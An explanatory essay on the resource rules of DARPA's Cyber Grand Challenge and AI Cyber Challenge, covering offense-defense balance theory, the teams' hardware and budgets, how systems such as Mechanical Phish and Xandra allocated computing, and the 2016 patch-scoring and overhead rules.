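# Resource rules in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge and AI Cyber Challenge

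## The two competitions and the meaning of offense-defense balance

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has held two public contests for machines that find and repair software flaws without human help. The Cyber Grand Challenge ended with a one-day final in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016. The AI Cyber Challenge, or AIxCC, ran from 2023 to 2025. Both finals had seven teams and a fixed-resource rule. Every finalist got the same computers in 2016, and the same money for cloud computing and language models in 2025.

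DARPA wanted both contests to help defenders. Mike Walker, the program manager who launched the Cyber Grand Challenge in 2013, said on the day of its final that it would bring closer a time when attackers "no longer have the inherent advantage they enjoy today", as DARPA (2016) reported. Nine years later the agency's director, Stephen Winchell, promised defenders "a much-needed edge" in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Both remarks are about what scholars of war call the offense-defense balance. A contest between equally equipped machines does not measure that balance, because of what the term means.

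### The Cyber Grand Challenge

More than 100 teams started the Cyber Grand Challenge, according to DARPA's summary page, *CGC*. A qualifying event on June 3, 2015 cut a field of 28 to seven, according to the *cgc glossary* by LegitBS, which ran the human hacking contest at DEF CON, the conference that opened in Las Vegas the day after the 2016 final. The finalists were CodeJitsu, CSDS, DeepRed, Disekt, ForAllSecure, Shellphish and TECHx. Each had built a cyber reasoning system (CRS), a program that finds software vulnerabilities, proves they exist and repairs them on its own. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) prohibited human assistance during the event and made it grounds for disqualification. DARPA's *CFE Event Plan* (2016) reinforced the ban with an air gap. It allowed no wireless devices inside the competition area and no cables across its boundary, and data could leave only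 by one-way transfer, for which the organizers used a robot.

The game was capture the flag, an old hacker format in which teams defend their own copies of a set of services while breaking into everyone else's. DARPA commissioned new programs for it, so no system could look up a known flaw. Each vulnerable service was called a challenge set. Play lasted 96 rounds of about 270 seconds, with unscored breaks in between. DARPA's accounts of the event's total length differ, giving either almost ten hours or nearly twelve. The start and stop times in Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, the official archive of the final, come to nine hours and twelve minutes.

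### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA issued the first version of its *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) on August 9, 2023. DARPA's partner was ARPA-H, the federal agency for health research, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed credits and technical help. The fullest account is *SoK* (2026), by Zhang, Park and colleagues, who had the organizers' database and the finalists' code. Several of them work at Georgia Tech, which supplied part of the winning team, so they are not outsiders.

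A semifinal in August 2024 cut 42 teams to seven: Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits, Theori, all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain, 42-b3yond-6ug, Lacrosse and Shellphish, the only name also among the Cyber Grand Challenge finalists. The final ran for about 143 hours, and DARPA announced the result on August 8, 2025. The systems worked through 53 challenge projects, each a code base or a change to one, and 48 of them counted toward the score. This time the software was real open-source code in C and Java, ranging from libexif, a library of 16,000 lines, to the network analyzer Wireshark, which has 4.9 million. Organizers planted most of the vulnerabilities by hand, modeling them on historical flaws, so that a language model could not recall the answers from its training data.

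Systems earned up to 2 points for proving that a vulnerability existed and up to 6 for repairing one. Both awards shrank with time, falling to half their full value at the deadline. Zhang and colleagues explain that the weights reflect how useful each submission is to a software developer, who gains more from a fix than from a demonstration. Systems could also earn points by judging whether warnings from other analysis tools were genuine and by linking their submissions about the same flaw.

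### One flaw, found, proved and repaired

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets some input make a program crash, leak data or run an attacker's code. Lunge Technology's *Final Event Style Sample Challenge* contains a very simple example, a practice program that competitors received before the 2016 final. A West Point cadet wrote it as his first C program. It checks whether a piece of text is a palindrome. It sets aside 64 bytes of memory for the text but reads up to 128 bytes.

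Those 64 bytes sit on the stack, the working area where a running program also keeps the return address, the place to jump back to when the current function ends. A text of 100 characters fills the space and writes 36 bytes past its end, which is called a buffer overflow. If the extra bytes overwrite the return address, the program jumps to a meaningless place and crashes. An attacker who chooses the bytes carefully may be able to make it jump somewhere useful.

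Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs to find ones that make it fail. It would catch the cadet's mistake almost at once, because nearly any long enough text triggers it. Other flaws are harder to trigger. Lunge Technology's *Overview of released samples* describes a practice program that recreates MS08-067, a notorious Windows vulnerability, behind a complex precondition. Only input that satisfies the precondition can trigger the flaw, and random input seldom does. To find such a flaw, a CRS needs some way of reasoning about the code, such as symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and solves for values that make the program follow a chosen path. By 2025, a CRS could also have a large language model read the source code.

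A proof of vulnerability (PoV) is the input or program that demonstrates a flaw, and the standard for one changed between events. In the qualifying event, a crash was enough. The 2016 final required a working attack, which LegitBS says could take two forms. A proof could show control of the processor's registers, which hold the values it is working on, or it could steal part of a "magic page", 4,096 bytes of random data at a known location in the service's memory. AIxCC returned to something like the qualifier's standard. A system had to supply an input that reproducibly made the program fail when delivered through a harness, a small piece of code that connects a fuzzer to one part of a larger program. A proof from the 2016 final was therefore harder to produce than one from 2025, at least on the same program, so it makes little sense to compare counts of them.

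A patch is a change that removes the vulnerability. Someone with the source code can fix the cadet's program by changing one number so that it reads no more than 64 bytes, or by making the buffer bigger. Systems in AIxCC edited source code in this way. The 2016 systems had only the compiled program, which is machine instructions without the source, and they had to produce a replacement binary that included the fix. Because a service could avoid a buffer overflow by refusing all input, both contests checked that patched software still worked. In 2016, DARPA's referees sent each service thousands of polls, which were legitimate requests it had to answer correctly.

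### Opponents in 2016, none in 2025

The 2016 systems attacked each other. Each CRS aimed its proofs at the services its six rivals were running, and a successful proof counted as a captured flag. Its score fell when a rival's proof worked on its own services or when those services stopped answering polls properly. Each CRS had to use a single allotment of hardware for finding flaws, attacking and patching.

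The seven systems in AIxCC's 2025 final worked in parallel on the same projects, each in its own isolated network, and had no opponent to attack. Proving that a flaw existed did no harm to another team. One team's work could affect another's only in patch testing, where organizers ran every patch against the proofs from all teams, so a patch that stopped only the crash its own system had found could still fail. But no system picked a target or reacted to what a rival had fixed. The final tested a defender's job, which is to find and repair a flaw before an attacker turns up. An attacker also has to start by finding a flaw, so the results have some indirect bearing on offense.

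### What scholars mean by the balance

The idea of an offense-defense balance comes from the study of conventional war. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) split it into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. The second is whether it is better to strike first or to wait, given the forces both sides already have. Jervis tied the first question mainly to arms races and the second to the danger of war in a crisis.

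Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), kept cost as the measure of the balance and argued for treating first-strike advantage as a separate concept. They defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If it takes a $3 million army to dislodge a $1 million army, the ratio is 3. A higher ratio favors the defender.

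Rebecca Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) compares the benefit of offense minus its cost with the benefit of defense minus its cost. It applies this comparison to Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment. In a policy brief on the article, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Slayton judges that the operation probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and that it set the nuclear program back by less than three months. Yet the perceived value of the nuclear program greatly exceeded the costs on both sides, so a determined attacker might spend as much again. Slayton also argues that an offense-defense balance exists only for a specific operation with a specific goal, between specific adversaries, and not for cyberspace as a whole.

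Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, raise a different objection, that many definitions assume a single ratio exists. They start instead from a contest success function, F(A, D), which gives an attacker's expected success when the attacker invests A and the defender invests D, and derive two measures from it. "Ratio-for-success" fixes a level of success and divides the defender's investment by the least the attacker must invest to reach that level. "Success-from-a-ratio" fixes the ratio between the two investments and gives the resulting success. Either measure can change as the investments grow, even if they grow in proportion.

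Their model of software flaws shows how. A zero day, in this model, is a vulnerability that the attacker has discovered and the defender has not. Suppose a system contains N vulnerabilities, and each side finds them at random, one per unit of effort, with no connection between what the two sides find. The attacker can then expect this many zero days:

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The attacker's expected number of zero days is the number of flaws it finds times the share the defender has missed. If N = 10 and both sides make the same effort, the attacker expects 1.6 zero days with 2 units each and 2.5 with 5 units each. The number falls to 1.6 with 8 units each and to zero with 10, because the defender has then found every flaw. Equal increases in effort therefore help the attacker while most flaws are still undiscovered and help the defender after that.

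Garfinkel and Dafoe rightly call the model highly idealized. For example, no new vulnerabilities arrive while the two sides search. They also point out that automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would favor the defender because a flaw that both sides find is no longer a zero day. They treat better discovery tools as extra effort on both sides and conclude that the short-run effect of automation is ambiguous.

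These accounts can lead to different verdicts on the same event. Stuxnet looks like a bad bargain for the attackers on cost alone, but it may have looked worthwhile to them given the stakes. Glaser and Kaufmann's definition requires a clear outcome, such as whether territory was taken, while Garfinkel and Dafoe allow for chance and degrees of success. Their ratios also run in opposite directions. Glaser and Kaufmann put the attacker's cost in the numerator, so a high ratio favors defense, while Garfinkel and Dafoe put the defender's investment there, so a high ratio favors offense. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds that scholars lean toward the view that cyberspace favors offense but have not reached a consensus, which is unsurprising given these differences.

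For contests that hand out machines and money, the most useful version of the offense-defense balance is Garfinkel and Dafoe's ratio-for-success, read from the defender's side. It is the amount a defender must spend, for each unit an attacker spends, to hold the attacker's success to a given level. This leaves out the benefits that Slayton includes, which a prize contest has no good way to represent.

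### Why equal budgets cannot measure a cost ratio

Two invented rules illustrate how an attacker's chance of success could depend on spending. If A is attack spending and D is defense spending, the chance is A/(A + D) under the linear rule and A³/(A³ + D³) under the cubic rule. The rules are not fitted to data from either contest, and real conflicts may follow neither.

| Defense spending per unit of attack spending | Attacker's success, linear rule | Attacker's success, cubic rule |
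|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 11% |
| 3 | 25% | 4% |
| 9 | 10% | 0.1% |

When A equals D, both rules give the attacker a 50% chance of winning. No one could tell which rule applies by watching contests between equally funded sides, however many they watched.

The difference between the rules matters when a defender has a target. Suppose a hospital wants to hold intruders to a 10% success rate. Under the linear rule, it must spend 9 times as much as the attacker, because A/(A + 9A) is one tenth, and spending that much is close to hopeless. Under the cubic rule, it needs D³ = 9A³, so D ≈ 2.1A, an amount it could plausibly request in a budget.

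An equal-budget contest shows the spending ratio that holds attackers to one particular success rate. If attackers win half the time, the defender must match the attacker's spending to hold that rate to half, under those conditions. But the contest's outcome determines the rate, and the defender probably wanted a different one. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, the organizers have observed success-from-a-ratio at a ratio of one. To learn the ratio-for-success at 10%, they would have to vary the budgets and measure how the success rate changes.

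The two invented rules may also be simpler than reality, because under them only the ratio of the budgets matters, so doubling both changes nothing. In the zero-day model, doubling both can make a large difference. With ten vulnerabilities, raising each side's budget from 5 units to 10 reduces the attacker's expected zero days from 2.5 to none. A contest run at a single budget level would not reveal this effect either.

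Neither competition ensured that A equaled D. In 2016 each team had the same total resources, but each CRS decided how to divide them between attack and defense. If one system put nine tenths of its effort into attack and its rival put nine tenths into defense, the two would be evenly matched. If both favored attack, attack would outweigh defense, even with identical computers. In 2025 there was no attacker, so there was no A to compare with D.

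### What equal resources are good for

Equal resources make it fair to compare designs. The AIxCC finalists designed their CRSs very differently. Team Atlanta combined many independent bug-finding modules with eight patching agents. Trail of Bits broke the work into small, well-defined steps and deliberately avoided high-end reasoning models, betting that mid-tier ones would be good enough. The team 42-b3yond-6ug built its search for bugs around traditional fuzzing and gave language models only supporting roles. If each team had used its own money, the ranking would have reflected their budgets as well as the quality of these designs. People in the field knew that raw computing power mattered. LegitBS illustrated the term "CRS" with a joke about Trail of Bits's system dimming the lights in an Amazon data center.

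This fairness covers only the event, though, and not the years of work before it. DARPA funded some of the Cyber Grand Challenge teams through research awards, while teams on the open track paid their own way to the qualifier and could expect a $750,000 prize if they reached the final. A ranking at one budget also may not hold at another. A cheap fuzzer might beat an expensive system of language-model agents when both have $1,000 and lose to it when both have $1 million. An organizer who sets the budget therefore unintentionally favors some kinds of design.

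A budget limit affects the outcome only if it binds, meaning that a competitor would have used more if allowed and got a different result. A one-hour limit doesn't bind for a fuzzer testing the palindrome checker, because the crash comes within moments. On the program with the complex precondition, the fuzzer may fail in an hour when a week would have been enough. The same limit can also bind for one team and not another. For example, a system that breaks down on the second day with most of its money left would not have done better with a larger budget.

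Unspent money is decent evidence that a cap did not bind, but not proof, because teams know the cap long before the event and design their systems to fit it. A team that would have paid for ten model queries on every function under a larger cap may settle for one, keep a reserve in case something goes wrong, and finish well under budget. The cap would then have shaped the system before the contest began, even though the team had money left at the end.

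## Identical computers in the 2016 final

Teams competed on unequal computers in the Cyber Grand Challenge's 2015 qualifying event. DARPA put a bundle of roughly 130 programs online, and each team ran its CRS on whatever hardware it had. For each program, the CRS could submit one input that crashed it and one patched version. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016), which collects nearly three years of the agency's answers to competitors, sets no limit on the number of machines a team could use in the qualifier. When DARPA staff later visited the leading teams to watch their systems work, only part of the hardware had to be on site, so a team could have rented the rest from a cloud provider.

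DARPA rejected a proposal to break ties by time of submission because it would be unfair to competitors abroad with slow connections or an awkward time zone. But it let teams use different amounts of computing power, and they did not have the same money to spend on it. DARPA expected to pay each funded team $750,000 for each of two year-long phases, while open-track teams funded themselves. Figures for the machines each team used are hard to find, so it is unclear how much their computing power differed.

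People could also intervene during the qualifier by starting the system, rebooting a crashed server or fixing bugs in the CRS. But anyone who had learned something by analyzing the challenge programs could no longer change the system, because DARPA considered that knowledge "fruit of the poisonous tree," a phrase from criminal law. For example, a programmer who read the system's own code could correct a misspelled variable, but one who ran a debugger on a challenge program and noticed that the CRS had missed a crash could not repair the CRS to catch it.

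Comparing the qualifier with the final does not show what equal hardware changed, because DARPA changed almost everything else too. The final required working attacks instead of crashes, set the systems against each other, and used programs that DARPA had asked their authors to make harder. Teams also had more than a year to improve their software.

For example, Team Shellphish's CRS, Mechanical Phish, crashed 42 of the qualifier's programs, about a third, according to *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018). In the final it found exploitable crashes in more than 40 binaries, according to *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017). That would be about half of the 82 challenge sets, if each came from a different one. DARPA's servers may explain some of the improvement, but the team had built its qualifier system in two and a half weeks, so better software could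 explain all of it.

The qualifier offers some evidence that computing power did not decide which teams reached the final. Extra machines help most with finding crashes, but Shoshitaishvili and colleagues recall that one of the teams that crashed the most programs failed to qualify because its patches performed too poorly.

### From a size limit to identical machines

In December 2013, DARPA told competitors that a CRS in the final had to fit in one standard equipment rack, a cabinet about two meters tall. This first plan would have given teams equal floor space but not equal computers, because a rich team could have filled its rack with better processors than a poor team could afford.

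In August 2014 DARPA began offering finalists a system with "hundreds" of processor cores as an alternative to bringing their own. The FAQ still listed both options just before the final, but all seven teams used DARPA's hardware. The teams may therefore have had identical computers as much because they accepted DARPA's offer as because of any ban on outside machines.

The supplier, Advanced HPC, built eight racks, one of them a backup. Each rack weighed about a ton and held 64 nodes, separate computers that work together over a network. Each node had two 2.5 GHz Intel Xeon processors, 256 GB of memory and two one-terabyte disks. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues confirm the 64 servers and give a total of 1,280 physical cores per team, which works out to ten per processor.

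| | One node | One team's rack | All seven racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 2 | 128 | 896 |
| Physical cores | 20 | 1,280 | 8,960 |
| Memory | 256 GB | 16 TB | 112 TB |
| Disk space | 2 TB | 128 TB | 896 TB |
| Maximum power | about 340 W | 22 kW | 154 kW |

The team accounts disagree about only one number, the disk space per team. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues give 64 TB. Davidson, in *A League of Extraordinary Machines*, a talk about the rival system Xandra, gives 128 TB, which matches the supplier's description. Both figures would be right if each node used its second disk to keep a copy of its data, which would halve the usable space, but that is a guess.

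The equipment needed 250 kW in total, more than the hotel could supply, and the racks ran hot enough to need liquid cooling. The amount of computing was less unusual than these requirements suggest. Over a final of nine hours and twelve minutes, 1,280 cores provide about 11,800 core-hours, equivalent to one core running for 16 months. Spread evenly over 82 challenge sets, that is about 144 core-hours each.

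Brumley (2018), whose company ForAllSecure built the winning system, Mayhem, describes a study in which Mayhem examined 37,391 programs available for the Debian version of Linux, using three years of processor time on machines rented from Amazon. Brumley puts the cost at 28 cents per new bug and $21 per exploit, which implies a total of $4,000 to $5,000. At that rate, the computing each team had on the day of the final would have cost about $2,000 to rent. This estimate is rough because it treats a year of processor time as one core running for a year, and because Amazon's machines differed from DARPA's. Even so, the amount is far less than the $2 million first prize or the salaries of the people who built the systems.

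DARPA ran the services under attack on its own computers, not on the teams' racks, and each CRS sent it patches and proofs to run there. Each run of a proof could last at most 15 seconds and use at most 64 MB of memory. A team therefore could not use the computing power of its rack during an attack. It had to do nearly all the work in advance and put the result in a small program. Mechanical Phish included a constraint solver, which finds values that satisfy a set of conditions, in its proofs so that they could finish the calculation as they ran.

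### The conditions that came with the machines

DARPA took a long time to decide how much human help to allow. In September 2015 it asked for comments on several proposed policies for the final. Under one, teams could debug their systems at any time but would lose the chance to score on any challenge set already released to them. Under another, there would be scheduled repair breaks, with new programs after each one. A third would allow human supervision only during the opening period. A fourth would allow no human help, even to correct a catastrophic error.

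DARPA chose full autonomy on May 27, 2016, ten weeks before the event, citing the public comments and what it had seen in practice sessions. It set up the air gap and also had electricians leave the cabling in full view so that the audience could check for hidden inputs.

The teams lost access to their machines at 3 p.m. on August 3, 18 hours before play was due to start, because staff had to remove the cable that carried the teams' remote connections and then certify the air gap, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Event Information for Finalists* (2016). Access could have ended much earlier. DARPA planned to move the racks onto the stage during a maintenance period that began on July 28, and it warned that the move might damage something and that access might never come back. Before July 28, therefore, every CRS had to be able to start up ready to compete.

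DARPA evidently restored access. In a talk three days after the final, Shellphish (2016) joked about its failed code freeze with a slide marked 11:54 p.m. on August 2, "~15 hours before access shutdown." After the cut-off, DARPA could start several games with the systems. Only one game would be the final, and DARPA did not identify it to the systems.

Teams started the final with equal hardware, but DARPA did not replace nodes that failed during it. Before the event, DARPA replaced faulty nodes under warranty where it could. It told teams that it could not rule out failures on the day and that they should design for them. It did not explain why it would not provide spares, although its referees could replace DARPA's own failed equipment and could discard a round if the computer hosting a team's services broke down. Losing one node reduced a team's computing by 1/64, or about 1.6%.

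A team could hand in a sealed disc with its software and instructions. As a last resort after a catastrophic hardware failure, the referees would use the disc to try to reinstall the system without the team's help. Following DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge CFE Event Plan* (2016), the referees watched for failures by monitoring warning lights, messages from each CRS and the power each rack was drawing.

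DARPA also did not guarantee teams particular machines in the months before the final. It reserved the right to move teams and reinstall nodes at any time, and it did not back up their disks. The agency mentioned this policy while answering a question about round-the-clock access and gave no separate reason for it. It advised teams to be ready to install everything on freshly wiped machines, and said that automating the installation might help in a disaster. These terms made it risky for a CRS to depend on a quirk of one node or on a file someone had copied there by hand.

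Practice time may have been the scarcest resource before the final. DARPA had one copy of the full game system for rehearsals, and the seven teams and the organizers had to take turns using it. Sessions were unannounced and lasted about 30 minutes, enough for only five rounds, so faults that appeared after many rounds were hard to catch. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues say that their system missed sessions "depressingly frequently" because it wasn't running when one began. Team Shellphish adds that several systems showed signs of overload in the final.

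The teams had identical computers but put different amounts of labor into their systems. Shellphish spent about three person-years on its system, most of it in the last three months. Its members believed that the company teams were smaller but had worked on their systems for the full two years.

### How Mechanical Phish used its 64 nodes

Up to 30 challenge sets could be live at once, which left a CRS about 43 cores, or two nodes, for each. DARPA promised to keep each set in play for at least ten rounds, just under an hour including breaks, but did not tell the systems when it would remove one. A CRS choosing what to work on therefore risked picking a program that was about to be removed, which would waste most of the time spent on it.

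Mechanical Phish allocated its computing resources with a scheduler called Meister. Other parts of the system proposed jobs, and each job got a priority that depended on the state of the game. Meister started jobs in order of priority until the processors and memory of all the nodes were full. When a higher-priority job arrived, Meister killed lower-priority ones to make room. Work on a challenge set that DARPA had removed got a low priority, as did attempts to build an attack from an unreliable crash.

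The jobs formed a chain that ran from finding a flaw to submitting a proof or a patch:

1. **Fuzzing.** A program called AFL altered inputs at random and kept those that reached new parts of the code. According to Team Shellphish, every finalist used it.
2. **Symbolic execution.** A tool called Driller retraced the inputs that AFL had found interesting and solved for new ones that would take a branch AFL had not reached. It then gave the new inputs back to AFL. Symbolic execution is slow, so the team did not run it on everything.
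3. **Building attacks.** One tool changed a crashing input byte by byte to learn which bytes controlled the processor's registers. A slower one, Rex, worked this out symbolically and could handle harder cases. A third looked for inputs that leaked secret data without causing a crash, and ran when cores were idle.
4. **Patching.** A tool called Patcherex added general protections to the binary, such as encrypting return addresses. It could do this without knowing where the flaw was.
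5. **Testing.** Separate jobs tried out the attacks. The team had planned to test its patches for speed and correct behavior as well, but dropped the idea after patches caused trouble in under 2% of trials on older programs. It relied on DARPA's feedback instead.

This design had no fixed quota for attack or defense. Five nodes held copies of the central database so that the system would keep running if one failed, and almost everything else could run on any node. The balance between attacking and patching changed from minute to minute with the job queue. Defense could take little computing because the general patches needed no prior search for a flaw, while a good attack usually needed all of the first three steps.

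Mechanical Phish also failed to use all its hardware because it could not start jobs fast enough to keep up with its queue. The team discovered this a few days before the final and found workarounds, but had no time to fix the cause. The system found those exploitable crashes in more than 40 binaries but produced only 15 exploits. A stray line of code had disabled part of the attack-building step for services made up of several binaries. The team blamed the rest of the shortfall on scheduling problems it could not identify.

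This is fairly strong evidence that the hardware limit did not hold back Mechanical Phish, at least in turning crashes into attacks. Twice as many nodes would not have removed the stray line of code, and the scheduler, which could not fill 64 nodes, would not have filled 128. More machines might still have helped the fuzzer reach a few deeply hidden flaws, but an extra week of debugging would probably have helped this team more.

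### How Xandra and Mayhem used theirs

The company GrammaTech and the University of Virginia, competing as TECHx, built Xandra. The system put its tasks in a common pool, and any free worker took the next one. This spread the load without central planning, and if a node failed, another worker could pick up its task.

Davidson reports that 80% of Xandra's resources went to offense, 10% to defense and 10% to management. If those are shares of nodes, they come to about 51 nodes for offense and six each for defense and management.

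According to GrammaTech's announcement of the result, Xandra used 2,400 cores to run 210 groups of fuzzing programs, which together made 1.8 million fuzzing operations a second. With 30 challenge sets live, that was enough for seven groups on each. The core count must refer to virtual cores, because the rack had only 1,280 physical ones, each of which could run two tasks at once. It is still higher than Davidson's chart implies, as 80% of 2,560 virtual cores is 2,048. GrammaTech may have included cores that did other work.

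Xandra devoted four fifths of its computing to offense, but the team's paper, *Xandra*, reports that the system came first at preventing exploits and only fourth at proving vulnerabilities in rivals' services. GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge* likewise describes Xandra as having good defense and "average offense."

The chart's label partly explains the 80% figure. Much of that share went to searching for flaws. GrammaTech says that the fuzzing groups fed a dedicated bank of tools for analyzing, patching and rewriting binaries. The attack and patching tools both used the results, since a crash could reveal where to attack and what to repair.

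A published breakdown of how Mayhem used its nodes is hard to find. Like the others, it fuzzed with AFL. Brumley's Debian study shows that Mayhem could spread its work over many machines with little coordination, since analyzing one program doesn't depend on the results for another. Neither fact shows how much of its rack was used for attack. By Team Shellphish's count, ForAllSecure fielded patches for only ten binaries, but that doesn't measure computing either, because a system can spend hours preparing and testing patches without fielding them.

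Teams could also waste their rivals' computing resources. DARPA made each team's patched binaries available to all the others so that their systems could look for weaknesses in them. Teams responded by adding code that crashed analysis tools or made them run slowly and use a lot of memory. One competitor asked DARPA for protection against this, but DARPA refused.

Team Shellphish considered the patched binaries too dangerous for its heavier tools, so it checked them quickly and used those tools only on the originals. It knew of no team that did otherwise. Xandra kept trusted and untrusted workers apart. A defender could therefore make an attacker's 64 nodes less useful with a few well-chosen instructions, while using almost no computing power of its own.

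### One pool for attack and defense

Attack and defense ran on the same rack, so a core turning a crash into an exploit could not test a patch at the same time. Xandra allocated computing time by planned shares, while Mechanical Phish used a priority queue. Neither approach shows the spending on attack (A) and defense (D) that a measurement of the offense-defense balance would need.

DARPA gave all seven teams the same number of machines, but the design of the final left defenders outnumbered because each team faced six opponents. If every team had split its rack evenly between attack and defense, each team's services would have had 32 nodes defending them and 192 attacking them. With Xandra's shares, it would have been about six defending and 307 attacking.

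Those ratios exaggerate the imbalance, though. The six attackers didn't share what they found, and since they all ran the same fuzzer on the same programs, they must often have found the same flaws. Six racks searching separately are much less effective than one rack six times the size. On the other hand, all teams began with identical copies of each service, so an attacker could use one exploit against every rival that had not yet patched, up to six in all. A defender's patch protected only its own copy, unless a rival copied the patch.

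The shared search for flaws is even harder to divide between attack and defense. Suppose a system uses 40 nodes for fuzzing, ten for building exploits, ten for patching and four for running itself. If fuzzing counts as attack, the system used five times as many nodes for attack as for defense. If it counts as defense, the ratio is reversed, and if it is split evenly, the two are equal. Even a complete log of every job on every node would not show which split is right, because the same crash can lead to both an exploit and a patch.

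## Limits on patches in the 2016 final

Each team had a rack of computers for producing patches, but a running patch could use very little extra computing. DARPA deducted points if a patched service exceeded a small allowance of extra time, memory or file size. It also gave the service no points for the round in which the patch was installed. In *House Rules*, Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018) explain the scoring system they designed for the contest.

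### The scoring formula

In every round, each team got a separate score for each challenge set in play:

score = availability × security × evaluation

A team's total was the sum of these scores over all challenge sets and all rounds.

- Availability ran from 0 to 1 and measured how well the team's copy of the service worked. It was the lower of two numbers, one for functionality (the share of DARPA's polls that the service answered correctly) and one for performance (how much overhead the patch added).
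- Security was 2 if no rival's proof worked against the team's copy in that round, and 1 if at least one did.
- Evaluation was the reward for attacking. It was 1 + x/6, where x is the number of rivals whose copies the team successfully attacked in that round.

A team could therefore score at most 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. DARPA's published records multiply everything by 100, so they show a maximum of 400.

Price and colleagues multiplied the scoring terms so that a team could not win by excelling at only one, so a team that attacked well lost more points for a slow patch. At an availability of 0.9, the score of a team that had attacked nobody fell from 2 points to 1.8, while that of a team that had successfully attacked all six rivals fell from 4 to 3.6.

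A successful attack halved the victim's score for that service, and additional attackers did not reduce it further. The qualifying event was much harsher on teams that left programs unpatched. There, DARPA tested every patch against proofs written by the challenge programs' developers, and a patch that stopped none of them scored zero, as did an unmodified program. DARPA dropped these proofs for the final because teams would keep changing their patches, and a proof written for the original program would probably stop working after the first round. In the final, an unpatched flaw therefore lowered a team's score only if a rival found it and built a working attack.

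fuzyll (2016), a security specialist who analyzed the published scores under that name, defends this choice. DARPA wanted systems that understood each flaw well enough to repair it, and without organizers' proofs only a team with both a patch and a proof could score well consistently. Price and colleagues are less sure. They write that their own proofs might have given teams more reason to defend themselves, and would have shown off the patching abilities seen in the qualifier.

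### The overhead rule

The performance part of availability depended on a single number, the worst of four percentage increases:

overhead = max(memory, processor time, wall-clock time, 0.25 × file size)

Processor time is the time a processor spends running the program, while wall-clock time also includes waiting. In the final, a patch could increase resource use by up to 5% without penalty. Only a quarter of file growth counted, so the program's file could grow by up to 20%. The qualifier had allowed increases of 10%, or 40% for file size, and had not counted wall-clock time.

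Suppose a patch adds 3% to memory use, 8% to processor time, 6% to wall-clock time and 24% to file size. The file growth counts as 6%, so the worst figure is the 8% for processor time, and the other three make no difference. A team could therefore let memory use rise to 8% without further penalty.

Above the free allowance, availability fell more than proportionally as overhead rose. DARPA published the curve for the qualifier, on which availability reached zero at 100% overhead, but kept the final's curve secret so that teams could not exploit it. Teams could only test sample patches on the real system during practice and see the resulting scores. Price and colleagues later judged that the secrecy caused too much ambiguity and led some teams to model the penalty incorrectly. The winning system, Mayhem, patched cautiously. Brumley (2018) explains in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future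 of Cyber-Autonomy* that if a patch added 5% or more overhead, Mayhem might do better to keep running the flawed original program, unless it inferred that someone was attacking.

Price and colleagues lowered the allowance to 5% to match what industry expects of a security product, citing the rules of a Microsoft contest for new defenses. They write that DARPA compared a patched program with the original, but DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set*, a guide for competitors, describes a comparison with a version that the organizers had already patched. When a competitor complained about the limits, DARPA replied that a human expert had written that version, so a good defense within the limits was known to exist. If the expert's patch needed 2% more memory than the original, a team measured against it could use about 7% more than the original without a penalty.

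The complaint was about very small programs. Computers allocate memory in pages, typically of 4,096 bytes. If a program uses ten pages, one more page is a 10% increase, twice what was allowed without penalty. DARPA refused to change the measurement and replied that human experts had long been good at limiting the number of pages they used. Price and colleagues concede that, for some services, a single extra page could push availability toward zero.

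The organizers had an unannounced remedy for this. They built a PDF file into every program, along with code that read the file and computed a checksum, and most programs needed neither. A team that removed both could use the memory and processor time it saved for its own protections. Team Shellphish also noticed that most sample programs had been built without the compiler's usual optimizations. Its system, Mechanical Phish, made the programs faster while adding protections, and its patches often had no net overhead.

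Price and colleagues found that many patched programs in the final used fewer resources than the originals. The overhead limit therefore did not constrain those patches during the final, although it had shaped the months of work beforehand. This partly defeated the limit's purpose. The organizers had wanted repairs aimed at particular flaws and had expected the overhead penalty to discourage general protections. They concluded that such a penalty cannot by itself force teams to make targeted repairs to small programs.

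### A round of downtime

Rounds lasted at least 240 seconds, with breaks of at least 30 seconds between them. If a team submitted a patch in round 5, the service was down for all of round 6 and scored zero, and the patched version ran from round 7. A proof submitted in round 5 took effect in round 6, one round earlier than the patch.

The difference mattered most for a new service. If DARPA introduced one in round 1, rivals could attack it from round 2, but a patch could run from round 4 at the earliest, after downtime in round 3. Even a CRS that immediately produced a perfect patch therefore left its service exposed in round 2.

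DARPA used the downtime to inspect the patch and release it to rivals, a step the organizers called consensus evaluation. DARPA justified this with Shannon's maxim, a principle in cryptography that defenders should assume the enemy knows the system. It was therefore risky to rely on a patch that only moved things around in memory and would work only if attackers didn't notice. Brumley adds that rivals could copy a good patch and use it themselves.

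Price and colleagues had hoped that rivals would catch flaws that careless patches introduced, but they found no evidence that anyone exploited one. Some teams used the inspections to set traps. One put an obvious buffer overflow into most of its patched programs, in code that could never run on DARPA's machines, and several rivals wasted proofs on it. More than one team also hid a back door in its patches to break into any rival that copied them, but no one fielded a copy with a back door.

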